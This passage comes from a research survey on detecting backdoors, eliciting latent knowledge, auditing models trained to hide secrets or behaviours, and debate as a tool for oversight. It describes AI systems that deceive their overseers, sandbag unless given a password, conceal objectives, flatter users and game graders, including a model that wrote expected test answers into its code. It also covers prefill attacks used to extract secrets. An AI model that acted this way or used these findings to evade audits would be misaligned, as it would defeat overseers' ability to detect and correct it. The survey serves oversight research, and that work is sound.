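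The same idea needs some changes for functions of real numbers, because the second question might fall outside the range of ordinary inputs. For a linear function, Goldwasser and colleagues choose two points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point alone looks like an ordinary random input. They extrapolate from the model's answers at those points to estimate the function's value at the input of interest, and repeat this several times to guard against altered answers. The number of questions doesn't depend on the number n of input variables, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But small errors in the model's answers on ordinary inputs can grow by a factor on the order of n. For polynomials of higher degree, the method uses more points and errors grow much faster.

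Another method produces an entire clean model. It applies to functions of bits that are weighted sums of parities, where a parity records whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of bits is odd or even. Every weight must be either zero or reasonably large, as in shallow decision trees. The method applies Goldreich and Levin's procedure, which finds the hidden inputs of hard-core bits, to the suspect model to identify the parities with nonzero weights. It then estimates those weights from fresh data. An attacker who keeps the model accurate enough on average cannot change which parities the procedure finds, so the clean model doesn't depend on the attacker's choices.

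These methods require two things:

- **The model is accurate on average.** The user can check this with a modest number of correctly labelled random examples.
- **The task has a suitable structure.** For example, the correct answers might lie close to a linear function, with inputs spread evenly over a known range. The user generally has to assume this. The attacker may control the model, but not the task.

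No such method can work for every task. If the correct answers were independent coin flips, a user could learn nothing about the answer they need from the answers to other questions. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether tasks common in practice have enough structure for such a method to work.

Their setting reverses some of the assumptions in the detection game:

| | Detection game | Defence without detection |
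|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | Attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the critical input | Chance | Attacker |
| What the defender can examine | The whole model | Only the model's answers |
| Goal | Recognise a trigger | Get nearly the same answer whether or not the model has a backdoor |

### What ordinary training might produce

None of these theorems shows that ordinary training produces models whose hidden behaviour is hard to detect. The impossibility result for circuits assumes an attacker who chooses the function directly. The Alignment Research Center thinks training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but notes that people already struggle to understand how trained networks work. That could make a trigger hard to recognise even without deliberate obfuscation.

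The centre studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Such a model would resemble f*, a reliably cooperative model would resemble f, and a sign that training was over would be the trigger. Training would tend to remove the bad behaviour if the two models disagreed on many training inputs, so ε is plausibly small. By the VC theorem, an unlimited defender could then win the game.

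But the defender's method depends on the trigger being random. In deceptive alignment, the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was still in training. A defender who trained new models to predict the right answer might also reproduce the problem, since similar training caused it. Checking how the model reaches its answer might avoid this. Developers can also observe the whole training process, unlike the defender in the game. In the circuit example, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger.

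*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a recent preprint, gives a more reassuring result about attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples. Such an attacker wants the model to learn a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training succeeds, the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and obtain a close approximation to the rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Kaneko reports experiments on four language models that agree with this.

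The result does not cover an attacker who writes to the weights directly. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a model has one. The defender must start with examples of triggers, which an overseer who has never seen the hidden behaviour would not have.

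## Experiments on models that know something their overseer does not

An AI system may have information that would change its overseer's mind, even if nobody planted a backdoor in it. Here, a model knows a fact if the fact affects what the model computes, whether or not its answers report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report such facts. Researchers have since built models with known secrets to test how well an overseer can recover the secrets. So far, clever prompting has usually worked better than looking inside the model.

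### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model takes a camera's recent footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the model has to take the tampering into account, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculations.

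Suppose the developers add a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions about the vault. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label correctly. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, called a direct translator, puts the prediction model's information about the vault into human terms. The other, called a human simulator, answers with what a person who watched the video would believe.

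| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| Theft hidden by tampering | Diamond | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there |

People cannot reliably label the hidden theft, so the training data leave it out. The two reporters agree on everything else, so it is unclear which one training would produce. If people sometimes label cases wrongly, the human simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistakes.

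The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, offered prizes for solutions. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training method it had considered, ARC could describe a model that would give plainly wrong answers despite knowing better, though such models might not arise in practice.

### How far the comparison with a trapdoor goes

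Like the holder of a trapdoor, the prediction model can settle a question that others cannot settle from what they see. In most other respects its knowledge is unlike a trapdoor:

| | Trapdoor | Model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Someone generated it on purpose | Training produced it |
| Form | Usually a short string or a small table | Spread over a very large number of weights |
| What an outsider has | The public key | For an overseer, every weight |
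| What hides it | A problem believed to be hard | Perhaps only our poor understanding of networks |
| How to confirm that one has found it | Invert a test value | Often no known test |

Several of these differences help the overseer. Ordinary training has no step that encrypts what a model learns, whereas the designers of a public-key system deliberately choose a hard problem to hide the trapdoor. An overseer can also give the model any input, restore it to an earlier state or train it further. Someone attacking an RSA key has only the public key and whatever answers its owner chooses to give.

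An overseer who can read the weights may still not understand them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training does not supply an interpretation. After training, a person or another model has to look at which inputs activate some part of the network and name that part, and a name that fits may stop fitting when the data change.

The overseer may also lack the necessary concepts. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, suggest that AI systems could have good internal representations of subjects that people do not understand natively. Their example is AlphaFold, whose grasp of proteins far exceeds any human's. ARC likewise says the core difficulty is translating between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Some networks can also hide behaviour from every efficient inspector, according to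 the detection theorems, although the proof relies on someone building such a network deliberately.

The last row of the table may matter most. Anyone can confirm a factor of an RSA key with one division, but an overseer who extracts the statement "the diamond is there" from a model has no comparable way to tell whether a direct translator or a human simulator produced it.

### Models trained to deny what they know

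Experiments get around this difficulty by using secrets that the researchers already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they had it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
- Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, without revealing what the instruction says.
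- The third gives advice that fits a user of one gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a single exchange. As a baseline, the researchers gave it only the prompt and the response. When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the response was often a refusal that contained no clues to the secret.

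The best methods worked without access to the model's weights. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related method makes the model write the user's next message, because training against disclosure mainly affects the model's own replies. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Neither worked well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

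Other methods used activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. One such method, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if they came from the last layer. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model whose secret word was "smile". The word's probability rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

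In the later tests, readings of this kind helped the auditor beat the baseline in most settings, but they helped less than prefilling in the settings where prefilling worked. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations at that moment. Readings from the same models before they learned their secrets barely helped, which shows that the useful readings came from the secrets.

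An earlier draft of the paper by Cywiński and colleagues overstated what the activations reveal. They had trained the secret-word and gender models on only a few hundred conversations, which biased the models' activations towards the secret. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data to prevent this.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

An auditor of a real system may not know what kind of secret to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to hide that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different kinds of access then audited the model, and three found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much the type of access mattered, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer.

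Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. After every audit it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights. It had another model write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continued as plain text rather than as a conversation.

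Tools that use activations helped with only some models, depending on how the researchers had trained them. They instilled each behaviour with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them non-revealing answers or by also penalising confessions. The table gives the average effect of the internal tools, compared with conversation alone:

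| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples and penalties | −3.8 points |

The hardest models were those trained with demonstrations and penalties, for which no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

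Useful information from inside a model did not always lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into labelled features, found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The same tool helped with a model that was biased against AI regulation. It revealed features about AI regulation, and the agent then identified the bias in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1. With prefilling that used prompts from another model, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16.

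Hidden abilities may be easier to bring out than to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which could study the models' activations, tried to tell these models from harmless ones and misclassified most of the models. Its deception detectors correctly flagged one underperforming model but also flagged harmless models that had learned odd habits, such as using double negatives. When the second team was later allowed to train the models, training on one correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. The team still misclassified most of the models, because training sometimes improved the harmless ones too.

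A trapdoor function cannot be broken this way. Anyone can produce an output together with its preimage by running the function forward, so another such pair does not help an attacker invert it. In this experiment, the ability that the password controlled was still easy to reach in another way.

### When looking inside helps

If a model truthfully explains its own decisions, an auditor can learn how it makes them by asking. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separate the benefit of such explanations from the benefit of tools that inspect a model's internals. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, each using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third to explain a false one, and a third to give no explanation.

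An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its other decisions. When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools, which measure how strongly each piece of information affects the model's output, raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Most of the other tools gave no reliable benefit, and mainly showed what information the input contained rather than what the decision depended on.

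Zhong and colleagues also prove that an internal tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). Here I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool gives about the model's next decision beyond what the sample decisions and the model's explanation provide. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and the tool cannot help.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) examined audits of models with planted biases in medical advice. The more often a model openly stated its bias, the more often an audit without access to the model's internals succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. Such audits may therefore be least effective on models that reveal little in their answers.

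### Knowledge nobody planted

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested knowledge that a model had acquired in ordinary training. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes an activation in English and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

The researchers gave the language model Qwen3-8B blog posts, book excerpts and English essays. They asked it to identify each blogger's age group, each book's historical period and each essay writer's native language, wording each question in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text. Its activations therefore contained information that it could not reliably report.

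The test does not carry over to Claude Opus 4.8, which was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The test shows that a weak model's activations can contain information missing from its answers, on questions that a stronger model can already answer fairly well. Anthropic has also used the method in real audits. During the training of Opus 4.8, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

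These descriptions often contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well a scoring model can tell a true description of an activation from alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions with one, two or four claims made false, the true description scored higher in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Reconstruction rewards a description for setting one activation apart from others, which it can do even if some of its claims are false.

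Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by briefly adding a reward for accuracy at the end of training. Keeping that reward longer made the descriptions vague. Extending the ordinary training did not solve the problem either. After the first 100 steps, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period, although reconstruction kept improving.

### Debates about a hidden text

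An overseer can also try to learn what models know by having them argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a text and defended opposing answers to a question about it. The judge saw their arguments but not the text. Debate raised model judges' accuracy from a baseline of 48% to 76%, and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same design so that the judge must decide from the arguments alone.

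*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, but results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information. On every type of task, debate did better than consultancy, in which one model argues for a randomly assigned answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes a reason for this from earlier experiments with human consultants, where many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

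### Missing information and missing computing power

When a judge cannot read a text, a debater can make up for this by quoting from it. If the question is whether a character left the house before midnight, for example, the debater can quote the sentence that mentions the time. A judge who can trust the quotation can then answer the question. The debater has to find the right sentence, but the judge can understand it immediately.

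A debate could also be about whether 6,895,601 has a factor between 1,000 and 2,000. The judge already has the whole number, so there is nothing left to quote, but the judge lacks the computing power needed to find the factor. For large enough numbers, finding a factor becomes infeasible. A debater who knows the factor 1,931 can still settle the question by stating it, because it is short and easy to check.

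A model's judgement may have no such short witness. The model might use patterns learned from millions of examples to conclude that a large program is safe, and the judge could read the entire program and still be unable to confirm this. The debaters would then need a long argument, which might be an obfuscated one. Success with hidden texts therefore shows that debate can bring out decisive evidence, but we can infer little from it about claims that remain hard to check when all the evidence is visible.

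*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to this harder case. The judges saw a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. In one condition the stronger model defended its answer alone, and in the other a critic could disagree. The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two.

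The critic helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections. On code, for example, the critic could supply an input that made the program fail. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

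Debate can also help human judges when there is no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single model did not improve it. Even after a debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

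Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. The debaters had no private text, but they knew more about the subjects than the human judges did, so the experiment does not separate missing facts from a limited ability to reason about them.

### The limits of planted secrets

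In most of these audits, researchers planted the secrets, so they knew what a correct answer would look like and could score the results. But planting a secret may also make an audit unrealistic. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to show one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, so behaviour that emerges more diffusely could be harder to find. A planted secret can also be harder to find than a natural one, for example when the team supplying the models is trying to defeat the auditors, as in the password experiment. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether interpretability tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

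Auditors may also need to know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors without access to the weights tested models trained to secretly favour one party. They detected the loyalty only when they knew which party the model favoured, and knowing the conditions that triggered it was not enough. In the vault example, the overseer would similarly have to think to ask whether someone had tampered with the camera.

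The tests of age, period and native language avoided planting a secret, but the researchers still had to choose attributes whose true values they knew. No experiment of this kind can include a fact that only the model knows, because nobody could score the answer.
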